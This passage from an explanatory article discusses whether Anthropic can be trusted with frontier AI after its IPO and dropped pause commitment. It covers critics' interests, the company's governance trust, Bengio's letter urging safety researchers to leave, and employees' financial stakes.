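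This is the best evidence that the institutes are not doing marketing for the AI companies. The evidence is stronger for FLI than for the field as a whole, because FLI can fund itself from Buterin's gift and does not need Anthropic's money. Small groups without such a large gift may find it harder to criticise a possible donor, and nobody can count the statements they decide not to sign for that reason.

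Other signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on models that, unlike Anthropic's, anyone can download. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, though he arranged for a one-dollar salary and no shares. Steven Pinker, who doubts the argument about extinction, signed too. The signatories agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with so much power, but they disagree about whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

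### Anthropic's answer

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that nobody would benefit if one company stopped while its competitors carried on. Dario Amodei takes a similar view of building AI at all. He has written that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic wants to show that a careful company can succeed.

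Amodei answered doubts about Anthropic's stock market listing just before he rang the opening bell on 19 November. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and said it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Anthropic's legal structure as a public benefit corporation is supposed to support that promise. Its directors have to weigh its social mission against shareholders' interests, and an independent trust can appoint four of the seven directors.

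But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders agrees too. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trust wanted to delay a model for two months of extra tests, for example, the founders and employees could act together to remove its power. The trust would therefore protect the public against outside investors much better than against the founders.

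Some of Anthropic's critics think it never deserved its reputation for safety. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that Anthropic's safety policy always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbot could do now, such as helping with fraud. She says the company has been dropping a "veneer of safety" that it used for marketing. Khlaaf and CAIS would disagree about which dangers matter most, but they make the same complaint about the company's image.

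### Can people warn and keep building?

Many people find it hard to believe someone who says AI might kill everyone and then goes back to work on it. Bengio (2026) discussed this problem in an open letter on 8 October, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He addressed the letter, headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

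Bengio wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that the danger was remote and that someone else would fix it. He called this "motivated reasoning", which means believing what you need to believe to carry on. He accepted that there are "real reasons to continue" inside the companies, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and he rejected the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China does.

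Staff who stay can reasonably argue that if a careful researcher leaves, the company may replace her with a careless one, and that nobody outside can examine its newest models as closely as she could. But her work may also make the models easier to sell and so help pay for the next, more dangerous one. She can't measure either effect, and she has a strong financial reason to believe that staying does more good than harm. NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are certainly spread very unevenly.

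A financial interest does not make a warning about AI false. It matters more when the person giving the warning also says that his company can be trusted to handle the danger, because he profits if people believe him. The public can therefore take a warning from Anthropic's staff more seriously than their reassurance.

People outside the companies have financial interests too, though much smaller ones. FLI paid one board member $470,826 through its payroll in 2025, while each of Anthropic's co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion. Bengio also had an interest, because he was recruiting the researchers he asked to leave the companies. He ended his appeal by describing LawZero, which had just received its government money, and said that it and similar groups lacked time "and people like you".

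Safety researchers can also work outside the AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he blamed competition rather than Anthropic in particular. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. An evaluator can study the models closely without a financial stake in their success. But METR still depends on the companies, because it sees only what they agree to show it.
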